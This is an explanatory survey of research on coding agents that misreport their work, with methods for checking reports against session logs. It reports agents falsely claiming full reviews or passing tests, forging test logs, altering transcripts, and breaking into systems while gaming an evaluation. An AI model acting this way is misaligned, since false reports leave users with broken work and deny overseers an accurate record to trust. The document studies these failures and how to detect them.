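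Agents that disclosed the gap reported their work more faithfully but missed even more of the defects (76.8%). Many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to detect. Disclosure still helps, because a user who knows that 113 proofs are unread can ask the agent to review them.

### Requiring subagents

In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told three Claude and three GPT models either to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents or to do all the work themselves.

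| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that touched every file | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Falsely claimed a full review, share of all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Misleading, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Misleading, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

As the last two rows show, agents with subagents produced fewer misleading reports overall because they finished more reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent almost never disclosed it. The number of runs in which the agent disclosed a gap fell from 66 to 12.

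There are at least two possible reasons, which the experiment can't separate. Subagents may have finished the reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted a gap, so the reviews still incomplete were mostly ones where that agent would have misled the user anyway. Or the subagents may have left skipped work out of their reports, which were all the main agent received.

### Would a larger context window help?

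All five folders fit into the context windows of all eight commercial models. The smallest window, Grok-4.6's, holds 500,000 tokens. The proof review would take up 76% of it, and each of the other tasks at most 27%. The other seven models have windows of at least 922,000 tokens. Smyth and colleagues did not establish that the folders fit into the windows of the four open models, so context limits may have affected those models.

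The clearest mismatch between report and actions is in the security audit. In one run, Claude Fable 5 touched 41 of the 100 files, reported that it had read the full source, and missed all four defects. The whole folder was 17,381 tokens, and the model's context window could have held it about fifty times.

This suggests that a larger context window would not be enough to prevent false reports. The model still has to request the files, and these agents stopped requesting them while most of the window was empty. Agents that had read nearly all of the material also claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read less than a tenth of it. More context could still help with a different problem in long sessions, where compaction may have removed earlier results by the time the model writes its report.

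### Work reports from real sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use, in which developers don't usually plant defects or ask for reviews of 519 documents. Its data came from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to log publicly.

The study sampled 500 sessions and took one work report from each where possible, which left 435 after unsuitable reports were removed. It then compared the claims in each report with the messages and tool results that came before it. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the record established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of those contained three or more.

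Yang and colleagues studied what such claims look like in a different sample, made up of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these claims into four overlapping categories.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
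| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean"; a later check found a formatting error |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An assessment that the agent had delegated suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound; the final report stated as fact that the component's output had no sound |
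| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) had been closed for over an hour when the agent made the fix |

In most of these cases, the agent had done real work but drew a false conclusion from it. The 225 tests did pass, and there was a fix.

There are three types of overstated success. In the most common type (110 claims), the agent said a job was complete when a required part was missing. One agent had to turn text fields into menus and reported that all the changes were in place, but it had changed only one form and not the separate controls on the same page. In another 71 claims, the code failed under a condition it was supposed to handle. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show everything.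 The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect.

In the remaining form, which accounts for 56 claims, the agent treats an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent repaired a plugin that made a program hang at startup, then tested the plugin with a stand-in for the program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but the program hung again on the next attempt. To report its work faithfully, the agent would have needed to give the test result and say that it hadn't tested the plugin with the real program.

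### What false reports cost the user

After a challenge, sorting out the problem took the user an average of 4.3 further turns and the agent 12.7 minutes of recorded work. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The minutes cover only the agent's responses and commands, not the time the user spent reading, testing or waiting to reply.

Yang and colleagues also classed 40.3% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Excluding the first complaint in each case, the share was 30.7%. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the broken software, which would have annoyed users even if the agent had reported it honestly.

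Agents often had to do more than correct the statement. One agent reported that a project's list of open tasks had grown from 6 to 14, although it had created only four. After the user questioned the number, the agent counted ten files, then had to correct a status file and deliver that change. In the case of the wrong repository, the agent had to find the right one and push the changes again.

### Who is in the samples?

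The 339 claims include only those that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users readily notice when a feature reported as finished doesn't work, but they can miss a wrong count or a mistaken technical explanation. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of false claims in general.

The 435 reports don't depend on complaints, but they have other limits. SWE-chat contains public projects by developers who chose to log their sessions, and a session may be missing if the developer abandoned its results. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. Claims they could not settle did not count as unfaithful, so the share may be too low. Yang and colleagues present 37.24% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat or for coding agents generally.

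A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), relies entirely on developers' complaints. It examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including sessions from SWE-chat, and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work.

This percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, which came from at most 17.7% of the sessions. But the count leaves out every false report that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention.

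Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over that period, so false reports didn't necessarily become more frequent. When they analysed code editors and command-line agents separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from this study's list of misreporting episodes, so the two studies are not independent.

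### Two tests with lower rates

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) found much less false reporting. He gave coding agents small projects and one-line instructions. Each project had a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check recorded which one the agent took. He ran each of 14 combinations of model and harness 12 times on these tasks.

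Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. But 12 runs are too few to rule out an occasional false report, because a combination that did this 20% of the time would have a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

Parikh also compared the agents' final messages with their command logs for all 18 runs of each combination. He looked for agents that claimed passing tests without running any, left out a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. He searched the messages for fixed phrases, so he could have missed a false claim worded unusually.

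In six further runs per combination, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex silently went along with the user in all six runs, and Claude Code in none. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six runs in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. With so few runs, the difference between the two harnesses could be chance, but it is a reason to test a model in the harness that people will use.

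The other test, from *AgentSWE* (2026), shows where false claims concentrate. Wang, Qian and colleagues asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. They compared each final report with the commands the coding agent had run, the files it had delivered and the feedback it had received. They did not count a report as false just because the delivered agent failed a later test.

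| | Building a new agent | Improving an existing agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all nine contradicted reports, the agent claimed to have finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. Qwen3.6 received feedback that its research agent's citations did not match the sources, and one round later it called the agent complete and validated.

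An admission of failure may therefore be more trustworthy than a claim of success, although there were only 21 admissions. An agent that writes "two of the five features don't work" has usually seen them fail, while one that writes "everything works" may not have tried everything.

In a third kind of task, Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to add features to existing agents, then checked what the modified agents reported. Of the 33 modified agents, 13 claimed results that their own records contradicted. One reported applying a change to a workspace exactly once when it had never applied it. These results shouldn't be added to the 61 reports above, because they come from the software that the coding agent delivered, and because each modified agent ran on six cases and was counted if it made a single false report.

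### Why the rates differ

| Study | What counts as a false report | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Agent claims a full review or hides the gap | 80.4% of 774 incomplete runs; 54.6% of all 1,140 runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Report contains at least one claim that the record contradicts or doesn't support | 37.2% of 435 reports |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer objects that the agent misreported its work | 22.6% of 16,118 episodes |
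| Wang and colleagues | Record contradicts a claim of completion | 14.8% of 61 final reports; 22.5% of the 40 that claim completion |
| Parikh | Agent takes a shortcut and reports the job as done | None in 12 runs for most combinations; 2 in 12 for Codex and Gemini CLI |

Differences between the tasks explain part of the spread. Reading hundreds of files is slow, and an agent can easily claim to have read them when it hasn't. In Parikh's small projects, doing the work properly took little more effort than the shortcut.

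The two studies also used different definitions. Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, including wrong explanations, while Wang and colleagues looked only for claims of completion that the record contradicted. A statement that goes beyond the evidence, such as the one about the plugin, would count in Yang's study but might not in Wang's.

The rate of false reporting also depends on whether one counts claims or whole reports. Suppose the agent in the payment session writes a report with six claims, one of which is false. Then 17% of its claims are false, but the rate is 100% if one counts every report that contains a false claim. If the user never notices the error, the report doesn't appear among the complaints.

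Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector, a tool they built to find unfaithful claims, on 2,356 claims from agents' reports. Their published results imply that about 480 of these claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. More than one report in three contained at least one unfaithful claim. The unfaithful claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. The average report had nearly six claims, so most reports would have contained an unfaithful one if these were scattered at random.

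The 37.24% figure is probably the most relevant to users, because it comes from everyday work and doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The 80.4% figure measures only how often an agent hides the gap after leaving a long review unfinished.

### Was the record out of view?

A false report can start with a summary that has lost the evidence, as with "Tests pass" in the payment session.

OverclaimBench shows that agents also make false reports even when their session history is still in context. In the security audit, the files, tool calls and report would have taken up a small part of the window, far below the point at which Claude Code starts compaction, so an agent that had opened 41 files still had a record of all 41 in its input. Compaction is harder to rule out in the proof review, which is more than twenty times as long.

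Subagents are a partial exception, because the main agent doesn't see which files they opened.

Like the other four studies, the one by Tang and colleagues gives little evidence of how often compaction leads to false reports. It traced only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, but GPT-5.4 assigned the causes from the conversation logs, where compaction may leave no visible sign. GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' in 72% of a test sample, and for episodes of misreporting, it could not determine the cause in 48.17% of its assignments.

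### Did the model fail to consult the record?

If an agent claims to have read 240 proofs but its log records it reading only one, either it didn't compare the claim with its tool calls or it ignored the result. The comparison would have taken a few lines of code, since the agent had the list of files and could run programs.

Some agents found their errors as soon as a user challenged them. The agent that had miscounted the open tasks listed the directory, which had been available all along, saw ten files and corrected itself. But Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent admitted the error, so they can't show how often a challenge leads to a correction.

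An agent's report can be wrong even when the relevant text is in its context. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked whether it was ready for approval. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reproduced it from memory instead of checking the one it was given. This is their interpretation of the reports, since they did not examine the model's internal workings.

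It is well established that agents write reports without checking them against evidence they have or could easily get, but this doesn't explain why they do it. None of the five studies tested whether requiring agents to check their logs before reporting makes their reports more faithful.

### Did training reward apparent success?

The usual explanation for why agents don't check is that training rewards them for sounding successful. Developers train models partly by having a grader score their attempts at tasks. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim of completion can score as well as a true one, and an honest admission that the task is unfinished may score lower than both. Training then makes false claims more likely. Tang and colleagues also suggest, as one possible explanation, that current rewards favour correct code and claims of completion because honest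 reporting is harder to measure.

Smyth and colleagues describe a second way that training can lead to false reports, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy, the model always does the work that it reports. Training then can't distinguish a model that has learned to finish the work from one that has learned to report it as finished. The two behave differently only on long and tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

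The direction of the errors fits this explanation. All nine contradicted reports in AgentSWE claimed too much, and overstated success was by far the largest category in the real sessions. If agents simply lost track of what they had done, some would probably report finished work as unfinished. However, most of these studies looked only for overstated claims, and users rarely complain that an agent claimed too little. AgentSWE is the exception because it also checked the agents' admissions.

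Reward aside, a model could also overstate its success by filling gaps in its report with what people usually write about finished jobs, since most of those reports say that the job is finished. The model in the proof test did something similar when it replaced the faulty argument with the standard one.

The closest thing to direct evidence is OpenAI's account of an older model, o3, which Smyth and colleagues cite. OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, because the training used impossible tasks while the reviews were possible but long, and nobody has published a comparison with the same models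 without that training.

The link between reward and false reports in current agents is therefore an inference, which Smyth and colleagues state they did not test. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of the same model, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that also checks the session log, then assigning both the same long reviews.

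## How can a report be checked against the session log?

A work report is easiest to check one claim at a time. Suppose the payments folder in the example session holds two files, payment.py and refunds.py, and the agent reports: "I read every file in the payments folder. All tests pass. The bug was caused by rounding." The session log includes these entries, shortened to the command's number, the command, its exit status and the result:

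```
 5  print payment.py                    0   all 200 lines
12  pytest test_payment_total           1   assert 107.49 == 107.50
33  print refunds.py, first 40 lines    0   40 of 310 lines
47  edit payment.py                     0   Decimal rounding; discount now before tax
48  pytest test_payment_total           0   1 passed
57  pytest tests/payments               0   212 passed
59  edit payment.py                     0   one condition simplified
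```

| Claim | Entries that would support it | What could still be wrong | In this log |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read every file" | A list of the files, and tool results with the full text of each | The agent read only part of a file, or the harness truncated it | The model received 40 of the 310 lines of refunds.py |
| "All tests pass" | A successful run of the whole suite after the last edit | The agent edited the code after the run, or ran only some of the tests | Edit 59 came after run 57, which covered only the payment tests |
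| "The bug was caused by rounding" | A failing test that passes after a change to the rounding alone | The agent changed something else as well, or never tested the explanation | Edit 47 changed both the rounding and the order of discount and tax |

The log contradicts the first claim and doesn't establish the other two. The whole suite might pass if the agent ran it now, and the old rounding might have caused the missing cent. To test the rounding claim, the agent could restore the old rounding, keep the new order of discount and tax, and see whether the test fails again.

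With only a few more words, the agent could accurately report that it read all of payment.py and the start of refunds.py, that all 212 payment tests passed before its last edit, and that it didn't test the two changes separately.

### Rule-based checks

An ordinary program can check the first two claims by applying fixed rules to the log. For the tests, the check passes only if the last test run came after the last edit and had an exit status of 0. Here the last test run is number 57 in the log and the last edit is number 59, so the check fails.

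This works only if the program finds every edit. If it looks only for calls to the harness's edit tool, it misses changes made by the agent's shell commands or by an automatic formatter. A harness could catch both by saving a fingerprint of the project's files at each test run and comparing it with one taken at the time of the report.

The common Python test tool pytest returns an exit status of 0 if the tests it ran passed, 1 if any failed and 5 if it found no tests. It also returns 0 when it skips some tests, so the program checking the report should compare the number that passed with the number in the suite. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, sorts the last test command of each run into five groups: passed, failed, collected no tests, not run, and unclear.

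*FeatureArc* also labels cases in which an agent dismisses a failure as unrelated to its work or older than its changes. A test run on the original code can support or contradict such a claim. If the agent never ran the test on that code, the claim is unverified. In the payment session, a program could check whether the same failure appears in a test run from before the first edit.

For files, a program can count the lines that reached the model, as Smyth and colleagues did, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. In 17.8% of the runs that passed their lenient test of one unique line per file, the agent had read less than half of the lines overall. A stricter test would catch these runs, but it would also flag agents that sensibly searched a file for the relevant part and never claimed to have read the rest.

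The program also has to recognise the claim in the report. A fixed list of phrases, like Parikh's, can match "tests pass" but may miss "the suite is green".

Exit statuses and the order of commands don't show whether a test checks what the user asked for. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every failed run in its experiments. In 75.3% of them, the agent either left out a relevant check of the path a user would take or tested a helper, a stub or another stand-in. For example, a routine inside the program could pass the agent's own test while the live service still used the old behaviour. The log would contain a successful test after the last edit, which would satisfy a rule based on exit statuses and command order. The figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often passing tests are misleading in general.

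### Checks by a second model

Judging whether a test is relevant, or whether an explanation follows from the evidence, requires interpretation. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector for this, using GPT-6 Astra. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the complete report and the part of the session log that came before it. It doesn't see later messages, because a user's complaint or the agent's admission would give away the answer.
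2. It picks out the claims that it can check.
3. It compares each claim with the log, guided by the four categories of false claims that the researchers had found in real sessions.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpt, the evidence and its reasons.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with a plain request to the same model: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods received the same 419 reports and logs, and the model given the plain request could also search the log. The scores cover 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports.

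| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Precision (P) is the share of the method's alarms that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags. F1 combines them as

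F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 score for unfaithful claims and the one for faithful claims, so the rarer unfaithful claims count as much as the faithful ones. About four in five claims were faithful. A checker that never raised an alarm would therefore be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

The published rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 60 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms, while the plain request missed about 195 and raised about 80. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 12.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7 to 15.5.

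In one report, the agent claimed that a list had infinite scroll, which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this error, but the plain request didn't. In another report, the agent said that npm, which installs JavaScript packages, had created a file called package-lock.json. The log showed that the file was missing before a successful installation, but no command confirmed that it existed afterwards. FaithDetector flagged the claim. npm normally creates this file, and the researchers counted the flag as a false alarm.

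The authors labeled these reports themselves, and their labels serve as the correct answers. They also designed the categories that guide the detector, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with it. They excluded claims they couldn't settle, so the scores cover only claims that people could judge from the log. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the categories or simply from making the model go through the report claim by claim. FaithDetector also hasn't been tried on logs from private companies.

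Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a whole report. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.24% of faithful claims. If errors were independent, a report with six faithful claims would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

A check can also combine a program with a model. In OverclaimBench, a program listed the untouched files, so the judging model only had to identify what the agent had claimed. The model didn't need the log and couldn't overlook a file in it. A harness could check "all tests pass" in the same way, using a program to find the last edit and test run and a model to interpret the report.

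### Linking claims to evidence while the agent works

Someone checking a finished report has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of log entries belong to each claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links claims to log entries during the session. Smyth and colleagues cite two claim-to-evidence ledgers, this one and another by Ko and colleagues that concerns search agents.

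LEDGER runs alongside Codex. Hooks, which are small programs that the harness starts at set moments, save data before and after tool calls. Another program copies the session transcript and turns it into numbered records. A second model then groups the records into steps and phases of work and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In the payment session, a reviewer could start from the claim "All tests pass", follow a link to run 57 and open its original output.

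In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran a new test for it. Its final report mentioned one passing run, but the ledger recorded which run had tested which part of the function.

A program produces the records, but the second model produces the links, so reviewers should trust the links less. If the model links a claim to an irrelevant test, the claim looks better supported than it is. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and call the ledger an aid to review. They didn't measure whether the ledger helps people find more errors or work faster.

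Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, propose requiring such evidence before an agent can finish. They analysed 547 safety failures that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub, and counted 189 instances of unsupported claims, forged evidence or unjustified assurances. They recommend that tools link an agent's claims to the commands it ran, the changes to the files, and checks of the machine's current state. If a check fails, the agent should stop safely instead of declaring success.

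In one reported case from September 2025, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then claimed to have reverted it and reported that `git diff`, which prints changes to the files, showed none. The changes were still there. If the harness had run `git diff` itself and attached the output to the agent's report, the user could have seen them.

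The harness has to supply the evidence, because a model can invent it. In 53 of the 189 instances, the agent forged evidence, such as a fake test log or a false history of changes. The proposal is a sensible response to these incidents, but Al Hasan and Biswas haven't tested it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the evidence should come from the system that owns the state in question. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a real health check that had passed, but it was for an older version, and the new one hadn't started. Only the deployment system could confirm which version was running.

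GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps facts between sessions as memories. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, each fact about a project includes citations to the code that supports it, and Copilot uses the fact only if those citations pass a check against the current branch. Individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers have had the feature on by default since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Microsoft's documentation for VS Code adds that the agent can vote down an outdated memory and store a correction, and that the system deletes facts that go unused for 28 days.

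To test the check, GitHub (2026) planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case. This is encouraging, but an obvious contradiction is easier to catch than a slightly outdated memory, and GitHub was testing its own product.

A memory about the code, such as that the payment module uses Decimal, can cite the relevant line of code. Claims about what happened in a session need citations to the session log, because no line of code records them. Examples are "The full suite passed on Tuesday" and the user's request to leave the refund code alone "for now".

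### Does evidence make reports more useful?

I found no published measurements of how these designs affect the faithfulness of reports, but one experiment compared what a model could learn from reports alone and from the full session record. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 37 repair tasks and asked a model 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. The model scored 52.0% on average when it read only the reports and 92.7% when it read the full record. For 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, its scores at the end of the work were 57.1% with only the reports and 91.9% with the full record.

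Checking a report claim by claim can't catch a risk that the report leaves out. In one session, an agent found that its change to Django, a framework for building websites, could cause a server error for some users after a password change. Its reports didn't convey this risk, so they contained no claim about it to check.

Mentioning such facts briefly doesn't help much. In 99 cases where a report had mentioned something without enough detail, adding another mention didn't improve the model's answers. Adding evidence from the record raised its score by 18.9 points compared with the mention alone. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, so an agent writing an ordinary report would probably gain less. When a model with the full record rewrote whole reports at the same length, the score rose by about 8 points. These scores measure what a reader can learn from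 a report. The experiment didn't test whether the reports contained fewer false claims.

### What the log cannot settle

The log holds only what the harness captured. Kim and colleagues warn that their hooks may miss some tool calls, so they also copy the transcript. Missing entries can make a true claim look false. In OverclaimBench, subagents read many of the files, and some harnesses stored the subagents' activity separately. If Smyth and colleagues hadn't collected those records, a file that a subagent had read would have counted as unread.

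Some claims can't be settled even with a good log. Yang and colleagues first collected 395 challenged claims, and for 56 (14%) of them the records didn't show what state the work had been in. Transcripts can lack the relevant code, images or details of the running program. A checker should be able to answer "can't tell" in such cases, because otherwise it would have to judge a claim faithful or unfaithful without enough evidence.

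An agent may also tamper with the log. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An append-only log protects against this only if the agent can't write to it by other means. Keeping the log on a separate server is safer than keeping it on the user's machine, as Claude Code does, because an agent with permission to edit files on that machine could presumably change the log.

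Even when the log is complete and genuine, the checking model can miss the relevant entry, as the working model did. Xu and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer at least partly from the full record, but the model still lost 7.3% of the possible score. A checker that searches the log instead of reading all of it can also choose the wrong search term or stop at an outdated result. If the model that wrote the report also checks it, it may repeat the same mistake for the same reason.

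### What checking costs

Rule-based checks cost almost nothing once the log exists. Parikh spent about two dollars on each pay-per-use combination of model and harness, or about 11 cents per agent run.

A second model has to read the log, or at least search it. In the payment session, reading all 150,000 tokens of results once would cost $1.50 at $10 per million tokens. The working model's reading of those results would cost about $8.90 with caching, so one full check would add about a sixth to that cost. A checker that works in many steps would cost more because it rereads its own context at each step.

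False reports also create extra work. Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged one, agents made an average of 35 tool calls to resolve it. They recommend checking reports routinely, and most thoroughly when someone will rely on a claim to decide what to merge, deploy or build on. In the payment session, "All tests pass" would need the closest check if the user were about to release the code. The explanation about rounding would matter more if the user planned to change the same calculation elsewhere.
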